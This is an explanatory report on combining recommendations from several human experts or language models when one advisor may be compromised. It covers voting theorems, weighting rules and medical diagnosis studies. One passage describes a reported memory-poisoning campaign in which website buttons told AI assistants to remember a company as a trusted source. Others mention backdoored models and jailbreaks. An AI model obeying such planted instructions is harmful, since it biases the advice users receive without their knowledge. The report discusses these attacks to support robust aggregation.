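# Combining advice from several experts or models when one of them may be compromised

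## The decision maker's problem

Advice aggregation means turning several recommendations into one decision. A patient collects second opinions, a minister convenes a panel of scientists, or a programmer puts one question to three language models. In each case, the decision maker has to reach a decision from answers that disagree and that they cannot check. Researchers in statistics, economics, political theory and computer science have studied how to do this well, often assuming that the advisors are honest. The problem changes when one advisor may be faulty, biased or hostile and the decision maker does not know which.

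*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) illustrates the problem with sports judging. Five judges score an athlete, and someone may have bribed some of them to raise or lower the score. The organisers must choose a scoring rule without knowing which judges were bribed or in which direction. A familiar rule is to drop the highest and lowest scores. How well it works depends on how accurate the honest judges are, whether they tend to make the same mistakes, how many judges were bribed, and what the bribed judges know about the other scores.

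### The model

The question has a right answer that the advisors cannot change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls a decision "correctness-apt" when some fact makes it right or wrong. Whether two drugs interact is a question of this kind. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that whether a policy is fair typically is not. The mathematics of voting for the truth does not apply to questions without a right answer.

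The correct answer, called the state and written ω, is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each of n advisors sends one report, which is either a vote or a probability that the answer is yes. The decision maker sees the reports x₁, …, xₙ but not ω. The decision maker's task is to choose an aggregation rule, which is a function f that assigns a decision or a forecast to every possible set of reports.

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) gives a real example in which three weather services put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv on a Friday at 77%, 60% and 90%. The average is about 76%, but the decision maker can't tell from the three numbers whether two of the services used the same measurements, or whether one of them tends to exaggerate.

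Sasahara and colleagues point out that a decision maker who sees only the votes cannot distinguish a unanimous panel in which everyone is right from one in which everyone is wrong. If five honest advisors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A unanimous verdict is therefore correct 98.6% of the time, but this reassuring figure depends entirely on the assumptions that the advisors are honest and err independently.

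The 70% is the advisors' competence, the probability that an advisor's recommendation is right. A coin flip has a competence of 50% on a yes-or-no question. Competence is an average over some class of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are right more than half the time in general may be mostly wrong on a narrow class, such as trials where witnesses seem honest but are lying.

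Competent advisors often agree because they are both right, so the useful condition is independence given the truth. This means that for someone who already knows the right answer, one advisor's mistake is no evidence about whether another also made one. Secret ballots do not guarantee this. Two jurors who never speak to each other still heard the same witness, and if the witness lied, both are likely to be wrong. Under Condorcet's theorem of 1785, a majority of better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as voters join, provided the voters are also independent.

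### Four kinds of bad advisor

In the ordinary case, an advisor is inaccurate but not compromised. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. Error rates ran from 28.2% for the best model to 35.6% for the worst. Nobody had tampered with the worst model, and its extra mistakes served no one's purpose. An answer key like Kohli's lets a decision maker tell which advisors are weak and by how much, but a decision maker without one may know only that some are weaker than others.

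People who know the direction of an advisor's bias can allow for it. In *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee*, Plott and Llewellyn gave a committee of five two advisors with known and opposite biases. The advisors knew facts that the committee lacked and did not tell the truth about them, yet the committee's majority votes came out as if its members knew those facts. So bias is not automatically a reason to ignore an advisor, and a biased advisor may also know more. Park and Squintani (2024) model a leader who can consult either a like-minded advisor with imprecise or redundant information or a more biased one who is better informed, and they find a trade-off between the two. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study the AI version of this problem, in which a user consults several agents that are each misaligned in a different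 way.

All this gets worse when the decision maker does not know about the bias. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a preference in the memory of AI assistants. Most were in "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. If an assistant did store the instruction, its advice would be biased in a predictable direction, but the user would not know to expect it.

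Several advisers can also share the same error. In the classical model of this, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every other voter copies an opinion leader's judgment with some probability. The panel then has fewer independent opinions than members, even if every member is honest and reasonably accurate. Kohli estimated that nine models together carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) calls the extra votes in such a case "nominal redundancy".

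The decision maker also can't reliably tell from the labels whether one advisor is copying another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Trying to identify the bad advisor in this pair would miss the problem, since each model might be serviceable alone.

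A hostile advisor chooses its report to do harm. The classic treatment is *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which some of the generals around a besieged city are traitors who try to confuse the rest. The paper shows that with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. That threshold does not apply here, because the generals have to agree among themselves and a traitor can send them different messages, whereas an advisor sends one report to one decision maker.

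Guo and Kong's version fits the present model more closely. In it, at most k of the n advisors are adversaries, who know the right answer and what the honest advisors have reported, and can coordinate. These assumptions are strong, but a rule that holds up under them also holds up against less capable attackers.

The decision maker typically knows how many advisors may be hostile, but not which ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a given number of the models on a panel are safe, without saying which, and allow the rest to be anything from unreliable to adversarial. They also warn against trusting whichever advisor looks most brilliant, since that advisor could be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that looked at the time like the best-designed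 option. Years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it.

The assumption that at most one of the five advisors is compromised is also doubtful, because it requires that whatever corrupts one advisor leaves the others alone. *AgentCity* (2026), a governance design for economies of AI agents, lists the honesty of the companies that supply the underlying models as a separate assumption, because one compromised supplier can compromise every agent that runs on its model. Five advisors that run on the same model therefore count as one for this purpose. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction between two attacks on language models. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to plant the same one in enough separate models to defeat the panel, while some "jailbreak" prompts, which get a model to bypass its safety training, work on many models at once.

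An advisor is compromised if a fault, or an aim opposed to the decision maker's, controls its reports. An honest advisor can be wrong, and can copy errors from another advisor, but it reports what it believes. A hostile advisor is compromised by definition. A biased advisor can be honest or compromised. A pessimist who believes their own gloomy forecasts is honest, while an assistant with a planted product recommendation is compromised.

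### Two benchmarks

The simplest test of a committee is whether it does better than its best member, the advisor with the highest competence. If following that advisor alone would have done as well, consulting the others was a waste of money or worse. Kohli's panel failed this test on one of the datasets, where the nine models voting together were right 77.7% of the time and the best model alone was right 84.2% of the time. Kohli could identify the best model only because the correct answers were available. Someone facing a single question with no track record doesn't know who the best member is, so the test compares the committee with a choice the decision maker may have been unable to make.

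The more demanding benchmark is the ideal use of the honest reports. Imagine an aggregator that knows which advisors are honest, how accurate they are and how their errors hang together, and that makes the best possible decision from their reports alone. Guo and Kong define the regret of a rule f as its extra expected loss compared with this aggregator:

regret = E[loss(f(all reports), ω)] − E[loss(ideal(honest reports), ω)]

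The loss might be the squared distance between forecast and truth. Guo and Kong look for the rule whose regret is smallest when nature and the adversaries act to make it as large as possible. They use regret instead of raw loss because every rule does badly if all the advisors know nothing, so worst-case loss would not help to choose between rules.

The ideal aggregator can always follow the best honest advisor, so it never does worse than that advisor and usually does better. A rule may therefore beat that advisor and still have high regret relative to the ideal. Babichenko and Garber (2018) note in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* that work on repeated advice usually compares a rule with the best expert, whereas they compare it with the optimal forecast in every round.

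How well an aggregation rule scores depends on what the ideal aggregator it is compared with gets to see. Arieli and colleagues let the ideal aggregator see the advisors' private evidence as well as their forecasts. In one of their examples, two advisors each see one coin, and the answer is yes when the coins differ. One coin alone gives no information about the answer, so both advisors always report 50%. Someone who saw both coins would know the answer, while anyone who sees only the reports can do no better than 50%, for a squared loss of ¼. Every rule therefore does badly compared with an aggregator that sees the coins, even though answering 50% is the best possible use of the honest reports. Comparing a rule with the best use of the honest reports is fairer to a decision maker who has only reports, although Arieli and colleagues show that regret can be equally high in other cases even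 then. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) applies the same kind of benchmark to a human decision maker in an emergency department who has two risk assessments to merge.

### Pooling advice and keeping it apart

The simplest way to combine advice is naive aggregation. As a working definition, this means pooling all advice on all questions and combining it as if every advisor were honest and independent. The literature does not use the term consistently. Arieli and colleagues apply "naive" both to simple averaging and to following whichever forecast is more extreme. *To Bayes or not to Bayes?* (2006) uses it for applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, as though the sources were conditionally independent. None of these methods allows for an advisor who is lying.

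This report uses "compartmentalised aggregation" to mean keeping the advisors apart, or confining each to set questions, so that a fault in one affects only part of the decision. A company weighing a takeover might let the lawyers advise only on the contracts and the engineers only on the factory. A corrupt engineer could then misstate the condition of the machines but would have no say on the contracts. This arrangement makes most sense when an advisor is unreliable only on particular subjects. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) includes such panels, made up of three real language models and five subject-specific experts, some of them corrupted on economics. It also tests panels with noisy members, whose errors are not confined to one subject that could be isolated.

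The closest established contrast is between "independent" and "collective" expertise. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019) analyzes whether a decision maker should let advisors exchange information before advising. The advisors in its model are worried about their reputations rather than compromised. Exchanging information improves their advice when there is little prior uncertainty about the question and harms it when there is a lot, so keeping advisors apart can make their advice worse even when none of them is compromised.

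### Five advisors, one of them suspect

This report uses one example to compare the methods. Five advisors answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each advisor is normally right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent given the truth. An attacker may have taken over one of the five, in which case that advisor always reports the wrong answer. The decision maker knows all of this except whether a takeover happened and which advisor was affected, and has no track record for any of them.

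To make an advisor always wrong, the attacker has to know the right answer. An advisor bribed to say yes whatever the facts would be right half the time in this set-up. Guo and Kong assume that adversaries know the right answer, and the example uses the same assumption. If the decision maker knew which advisor always answered wrongly, that advisor would be the most informative of the five, because the opposite of its answer would always be right. Without that knowledge, a decision maker who picks one advisor at random after a takeover is right only 56% of the time, compared with 70% when all five are honest.

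The votes themselves give some hint of whether a takeover has happened. The chances of each split follow from the binomial distribution:

| Split of the five votes | All five honest | One taken over |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.1% | 0.8% |
| 4–1 | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| 3–2 | 44.1% | 67.6% |

A 3–2 split is only about one and a half times as likely with an attacker present as without, so it is weak evidence of an attack. Honest advisors at this level of competence disagree most of the time. Unanimity is much stronger evidence that everyone is honest, because it is about twenty times as likely on an honest panel as on one with a captured member. But the captured member is always wrong, so on the rare occasions when such a panel agrees, its answer is wrong. If there is a 50% chance that a member has been captured, a unanimous answer is right 94% of the time, compared with 98.6% when all the advisors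 are known to be honest.

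## When a vote beats the best advisor

Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than the people who cast it. It concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer and an odd number n of advisors, who all have the same competence p and err independently. The majority is right whenever more than half of the advisors are right. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k advisors out of n. Adding up the cases in which k is more than half of n gives the accuracy of the vote:

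P(n, p) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n+1)/2 to n

If p is above one half, P(n, p) rises toward 1 as n grows. With three advisors of competence 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority's accuracy is 83.7% with five such advisors, 87.4% with seven and 97.4% with twenty-one.

The reason is easiest to see by adding advisors two at a time. Two newcomers change the outcome only if the existing majority is a single vote wide and both of them vote against it. They may overturn a wrong majority or a right one, and if p is above one half the first is more likely. Writing n as 2m+1, the gain from the extra pair is

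P(n+2, p) − P(n, p) = C(n,m) [p(1−p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p−1)

When each advisor is right 70% of the time, going from one advisor to three raises the majority's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, going from three to five adds 5.3, and going from five to seven adds 3.7. The sign of the gain depends only on the last factor, 2p−1. Extra advisors make no difference when p is exactly one half, and every extra pair lowers accuracy when p is below one half. For example, advisors who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority 21.6% of the time in a group of three and 16.3% in a group of five.

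Among equally competent advisors who beat a coin flip and err independently, the vote always beats the best member. But dividing a fixed amount of time among several advisors may still be worse than giving it all to one. *More, better or different* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) compares one advisor who spends the whole time budget on a question with three who each get a third of it. It assumes that competence starts at one half and grows in proportion to the time spent. An advisor who would reach 0.8 with the full budget would reach only 0.6 with a third of it, and three advisors at 0.6 vote correctly 64.8% of the time. In this model, the committee can beat the lone advisor only if each member's competence grows more than twice as fast as the lone advisor's.

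If one of the five advisors is compromised, the vote's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 65.2%, because the majority is then right only when at least three of the four honest advisors are. The vote is still more accurate than an advisor picked at random (56%), but less accurate than any one of the honest advisors (70%).

### The condition for three advisors

Real advisors differ in skill, and then the vote can lose to its best member even when everyone is honest. Take three advisors with competences p₁, p₂ and p₃, all above one half, and let the first be the best. The majority departs from the best member's answer only when the other two agree with each other against it. If the other two are right, which happens with probability (1−p₁)p₂p₃, the vote corrects a mistake. If they are wrong, which happens with probability p₁(1−p₂)(1−p₃), the vote introduces one. The vote therefore beats the best member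 exactly when the corrections are more likely than the new mistakes, which rearranges to

p₁/(1−p₁) < p₂/(1−p₂) × p₃/(1−p₃)

An advisor with competence p has odds of p/(1−p) of being right. For example, an advisor with a competence of 0.8 has odds of 4, because it is right four times for every time it is wrong. A vote among three advisors beats the best one only if the best one's odds are lower than the product of the odds of the other two.

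Suppose three advisors have competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The product of the weaker two's odds is about 5.4, which exceeds the best advisor's odds of 4, so the condition holds. The weaker two correct the best advisor on 9.8% of questions and wrongly overrule it on 7.2%, so the vote is right 82.6% of the time, against 80% for the best advisor alone. If the competences are instead 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the condition fails, because the product of the weaker two's odds is 2.25 and the best advisor's odds are 9. The weaker two then correct the best advisor on 3.6% of questions and wrongly overrule it on 14.4%, so the vote is right 79.2% of the time, against 90% for the best advisor alone.

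When the two weaker advisors are equally good, the condition gives a ceiling on how far ahead the best member can be before the vote stops paying:

| Competence of each of the other two | The vote wins if the best member is below |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 |

When the other advisors are barely better than chance, a vote beats the best advisor only if the best is only slightly more accurate than they are. If two advisors are each right 55% of the time, combining their votes with a third advisor's improves on the third alone only if the third is right less than 60% of the time.

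A panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 does slightly better by majority vote than a panel of three advisors at 0.7, which has the same average competence and is right 78.4% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström give the extreme example of competences of 1, 1 and 0.1, which also average 0.7 and produce a majority that is never wrong. They add that this is no argument for diversity as such, since the majority is right because the two highly competent members outvote the weak one. When a mixed panel does worse than its best member, it is because that member is much better than the average, so the vote has a higher accuracy to beat.

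### Weighting the votes

A decision maker who knows that the competences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has no reason to count the votes equally. The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that the advisors err independently. A yes from an advisor of competence p is p/(1−p) times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, and a no is as many times more likely if the answer is no. Independence allows the decision maker to multiply these ratios together across advisors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each advisor contributes

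w = log(p/(1−p))

to the side it votes for, and the side with the larger total is the more probable answer. If yes was already more likely than no before anyone spoke, the log of those prior odds goes on the yes side as one more vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for combining language models.

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no rule has a lower probability of error than the log-odds rule under these assumptions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. Every pattern of right and wrong advisors has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped. The two patterns can produce identical votes, so no rule can decide correctly in both. In every pair, the log-odds rule decides correctly for the more likely pattern.

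Using natural logarithms, an advisor with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of 0, one at 0.6 has 0.41, one at 0.7 has 0.85 and one at 0.9 has 2.20. It therefore takes six advisors at 0.6, all agreeing, to outvote one at 0.9.

Following the best advisor is itself a weighted vote, with a weight of 1 for that advisor and 0 for the rest. Since the log-odds rule is the best of all rules, it can never do worse than that. It does strictly better whenever the other advisors, voting together, could outweigh the best one, which happens when the product of their odds exceeds the best advisor's odds. With three better-than-chance advisors, either any two can outvote the third and the rule amounts to a simple majority, or the best advisor outweighs the other two combined and decides alone. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of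 the second case, in which the advisors' accuracies are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the best advisor.

If two of five advisors are each right 90% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either strong advisor. The log-odds rule follows the two strong advisors when they agree and otherwise goes with the majority of the other three, and it is right 92.7% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) works through a five-voter example with this structure and remarks that the benefit of giving some weight to less competent voters, rather than relying on the expert, may seem counterintuitive.

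Berend and Kontorovich also measure how much each advisor is worth to a committee that uses the optimal weights. They add up (p−½) log(p/(1−p)) over all the advisors and call the total Φ, the committee potential. They prove that the probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2). They also prove a lower bound, so the error of a growing committee goes to zero exactly when Φ grows without limit. For five advisors at 0.7, the upper bound is too loose to be useful, at 65% when the true error rate is 16%. For a hundred such advisors, it is below 0.03%. Weak advisors add little to Φ, and it takes about twenty-two at 0.6 to contribute as much as one at 0.9.

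*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a group of language models beats its best member can depend on how their answers are combined. The paper tested nine small models, of up to 3 billion parameters, on the same 1,560 questions. The best model alone was right about 75% of the time, while a plain majority vote was right about 63% of the time, judging by the reported gains over it. A rule that weighted the models and used each one's full spread of probability over the possible answers, instead of only its top choice, reached 76.9%. Weighting accounted for 5.5 points of the improvement over a plain majority, and using the full probabilities accounted for the other 8.4.

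An advisor who is wrong more often than right gets a negative log-odds weight, so the vote counts for the other side. This works on an advisor who is wrong by accident. Bai and colleagues warn against using it on a hostile advisor, who could start telling the truth so that the decision maker reverses it. They recommend giving a hostile advisor zero weight.

A more serious problem is that the weights concentrate power in the advisor with the best reputation. With competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the log-odds rule always follows the strong advisor, so an attacker who controls that advisor controls every decision. Under equal votes, the two weaker advisors can still overrule a compromised colleague when both are right, which happens 36% of the time. A decision maker who can estimate the risk of compromise should include it in the weight. If the strong advisor has a probability c of being compromised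 and always wrong, its overall competence is 0.9 × (1−c). Once c passes 23%, that figure drops below 0.692, the ceiling in the table for colleagues at 0.6, and equal votes become the better rule.

### Evidence from pooled diagnoses

Medicine offers some of the best tests of these results, because many doctors can judge the same case separately and researchers can check their answers against a reference diagnosis. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed two sets of lower-spine images. In one, 13 chiropractors and radiologists had each read the same 300 X-rays, of which 50 showed a serious abnormality. In the other, 14 readers had divided up three sets of 100 magnetic resonance images. The study combined the separate readings into artificial groups and scored each group's majority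 verdict on Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images caught plus the share of normal images cleared, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1.

The majority did better than the average reader in all 250 simulated groups at each size from three to nine on the X-rays, and in all 24 groups of three on the MR images. In groups of three, the majority also did better than the best reader when the members' scores differed from one another by less than about 0.17 on average, but worse when they differed by more. The team identified the best reader on 70% of the images and compared that reader with the majority on the other 30%, so that luck on the first set would not affect the comparison.

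That figure roughly matches what the three-advisor condition predicts. If one reader is better than two equal colleagues, an average difference of 0.17 puts the best reader about 0.255 ahead on the index. For readers who are equally good at spotting abnormal and normal images, that is a lead of about 13 percentage points in competence. According to the table above, a vote can beat the best reader up to a lead of 14.5 points over two colleagues at 0.7, or 9 points over two at 0.6. However, the formula assumes independent errors, which readers looking at the same image are unlikely to make.

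Breast and skin cancer diagnoses show the same pattern. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that pooled mammogram readings outperformed the best radiologist. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) concluded that similarity in the doctors' accuracy was a key factor in whether this happens. According to *Diagnoses*, a summary of the work by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the study used more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, and a group did better than its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate. This held for different group sizes and whether the best doctor was very good or only fairly good. It also held when the group adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis instead of the majority's.

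The largest gains come from a study with a more lenient benchmark. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where 2,069 doctors and medical students had submitted ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The study pooled the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time, pairs 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when each person and each group was allowed only one diagnosis, a test that removes the advantage a pooled list can gain by collecting three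 guesses from people who made only one each.

These figures compare a group with its average member. The study has no direct test against the best member, but it does include specialists in the relevant field, whom a patient would probably choose as the best. On 166 cases within their own specialties, 54 specialists were correct 66.3% of the time. Two non-specialists pooled reached 77.7%, and nine reached 85.5%. The specialists were only about two points more accurate than doctors from other fields (63.9%), so this was a group of near-equals, where the theory predicts that pooling should do better.

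Choosing the best member by reputation worked even less well among general practitioners. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, pooled the diagnoses of 260 British GPs on nine written cases and of 30 GPs who examined actors playing twelve patients. A group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average GP's in every condition of both studies. It was also more accurate than the diagnosis of the most confident or most experienced member, and following the most experienced member was generally worse than relying on an average GP. More experienced GPs were, if anything, slightly less accurate, while confidence correlated with accuracy on the written cases but not with the actors. Without a record of right and wrong answers, a decision maker who tries to pick the best member may therefore pick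 someone no better than the rest.

Without computer assistance, pooling lowered accuracy for five of the twelve acted patients, mostly on the hardest cases. This is a variant of the reversal below one half. GPs can name many diseases, so the right diagnosis can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common answer. Where most GPs who err make the same mistake, a bigger group is more likely to adopt it. Even when GPs are highly competent on average, pooling can therefore lower accuracy on some cases, and the patient has no way to tell.

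Groups that include language models sometimes beat their best member and sometimes only match it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project to five models of the GPT-4 generation and weighted each model's list by its accuracy on a separate portion of the cases. The combined list was more likely than any single model's to include the right diagnosis in its top five, but only about as likely as the best model's to rank it first. Adding physicians raised accuracy further, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. A weaker advisor can therefore be worth consulting if it tends to be right where the stronger one is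 wrong.

Voting helps much less when the advisors make the same mistakes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three classifiers to identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. They are right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and a majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best classifier. The paper calls this consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak correlation. The correlation seems stronger than that, because a majority vote of three independent classifiers with these accuracies would be right 94.3% of the time, so most of the possible gain is lost. All three classifiers run on the same underlying model.

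### When the best forecaster beats the group

*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (Sniezek, 1989) describes an experiment in which the best member came out ahead. According to an account by Newell and colleagues, quoted in *Improving deliberation* on jasoncollins.blog, groups of five undergraduates saw 14 months of figures for a campus general store and predicted the next month's sales. Each student first made a private estimate, and the average of the five served as the baseline. Each group then used one of four methods to reach a joint forecast: discussing it to reach a consensus, listing reasons why the average might be too high or too low, exchanging anonymous estimates over several rounds (the Delphi method), or choosing one member as a "dictator" whose estimate would stand for the group.

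All four methods improved on the average, but not by much. Consensus cut the error by 0.8%, listing reasons by 1.3%, Delphi by 2.3% and choosing a dictator by 7.5%. The best members' own estimates had 11.6% less error than the average. The groups were fairly good at finding their best forecaster, but after the discussion the dictators moved their estimates towards the group average, which raised their error by 8.5%.

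Averaging works when errors in opposite directions cancel, but the paper's abstract describes the students' initial forecasts as biased, which limits how much can cancel. Another reason to discount the 11.6% is that when five people guess a number, someone will come closest even if all five are equally skilled. Part of a best member's lead may therefore be luck that nobody could have foreseen. The spine-image study guarded against this by choosing the best reader on one set of images and testing on another. The dictator groups are a better guide to what a decision maker could achieve, because they had to choose before they knew the answer.

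### Weights from a short record

The log-odds rule requires knowing each advisor's competence, which in practice a decision maker has to estimate from past cases. If an advisor was right on k of m past questions, the obvious estimate is k/m. With a short record, putting this estimate into the formula can easily do worse than counting the votes equally.

If the five honest advisors, each right 70% of the time, have each answered five earlier questions, any one of them has a 17% chance of a perfect record, and the chance that at least one does is 60%. A perfect record gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, which the formula turns into an infinite weight. If exactly one advisor has a perfect record, the decision maker ignores the other four and is right 70% of the time, whereas equal votes would be right 83.7% of the time. After ten past questions each, the chance of at least one perfect record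 is still 13%.

Less extreme luck can have the same effect. Suppose the advisors' true competences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, for which the best rule is a simple majority. After twenty questions, the best advisor may well have 18 right and the others 13 each. The estimated odds are then 9 for the best advisor and about 3.4 for the product of the other two, so the weighted vote always follows the best advisor. Accuracy drops from 82.6% to 80% because the record, though it correctly identified the best advisor, exaggerated that advisor's lead.

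Equal weights have no estimation error. They lose accuracy only to the extent that the advisors differ in reliability, and small differences take many past questions to detect. Telling an advisor who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time with reasonable confidence takes about 150 past questions for each. Berend and Kontorovich give a sample size that is sufficient for accurate weights. For five advisors who are each right 70% of the time, it is about 1,800 past questions per advisor to be 95% sure that every estimated weight is within 0.5 of the true value of 0.85. Their condition is cautious, and a standard approximation puts the number closer to 125, but few decision makers have even that many comparable cases with known answers. Rozza and colleagues note that in the older literature on pooling opinions, equal weights often perform about as well as fitted ones.

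Bai and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if the estimates do not systematically overstate or understate competence, the weighted vote is exactly as accurate as the decision maker expects. They also show that the loss from using estimates instead of the true competences is small and hardly depends on the number of advisors. Underestimating an advisor usually does less harm than overestimating one. But the condition on the estimates matters a great deal, and raw success rates from short records fail to meet it at the extremes. An advisor who has been right five times out of five gets an estimate of 100%, which is too high on average for advisors with that record.

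Berend and Kontorovich prove that no way of turning records into decisions is best for all possible competences, so any fix must use something from outside the record. One option they analyse sets each weight to k/m − ½, which is always finite but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding advisor. The other starts from a prior belief about how competent such advisors usually are. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that this gives an optimal rule if the prior is correct. In effect, the decision maker adds imaginary past cases to every advisor's record before computing the odds. Suppose experience with similar panels suggests a competence of around 0.7, and the decision maker counts this belief as twenty cases, 14 right and 6 wrong. An advisor with five out of five then has odds of 19 to 6 instead of infinity, and one with three out of five has odds of 17 to 8. If one member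 of the panel has the perfect record and the other four have three out of five, any three of them outvote any two, so the weighted rule gives the same decisions as a simple majority.

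## When leaving an advisor out helps

The log-odds rule ignores an advisor only if that advisor is exactly as accurate as a coin flip. It gives a habitual liar a negative weight, so the liar's advice counts as evidence for the opposite answer. People who suspect an advisor usually want to ignore it entirely. This is sometimes right, depending on how much they know about the advisor and how freely they can use the advice.

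### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof as a response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on everything they know, when one based only on the jockey's reputation is just as correct relative to that one fact. Good's answer was that the better-informed probability leads to choices that do at least as well on average.

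The proof compares two ways of choosing. The decision maker has several possible acts and does not know which hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Act j is worth uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Without the evidence, they have to settle on one act, and the best they can expect is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

With the evidence, which can come out as E₁, E₂ and so on, they can pick a different act for each outcome. They then expect

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

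Choosing an act after seeing the evidence has an expected value at least as high as choosing beforehand, because someone who can choose separately for each outcome can still choose the same act every time. The two expected values are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Torsell finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

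A further advisor's recommendation is evidence in this sense. Suppose the other four advisors in the running example are honest and have split 2–2, so that yes and no are equally likely. Without the fifth advisor, the decision maker is right half the time. If the fifth is right 70% of the time, following it raises that to 70%. If it is right only 35% of the time, doing the opposite raises it to 65%. If it is right exactly half the time, the decision maker's accuracy stays at 50%.

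Good's theorem is about one person with particular beliefs and stakes. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information across all decisions. He called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, gives the modern form of the result. One source is at least as good as a second for every decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling part of it, with no further knowledge of the truth. Statisticians call this garbling. The votes of four out of five advisors are a garbling of all five votes, because discarding one vote produces them. Someone who can make full use of all five reports therefore has no reason to prefer four, whatever is at stake.

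All of this assumes that the decision maker knows how the reports came about. The term P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) covers probabilities such as the chance that an advisor says yes when the answer is no, and a decision maker who gets that chance wrong can make a worse decision by listening. We must also assume that listening uses no resources and changes nothing else, including what the other advisors report.

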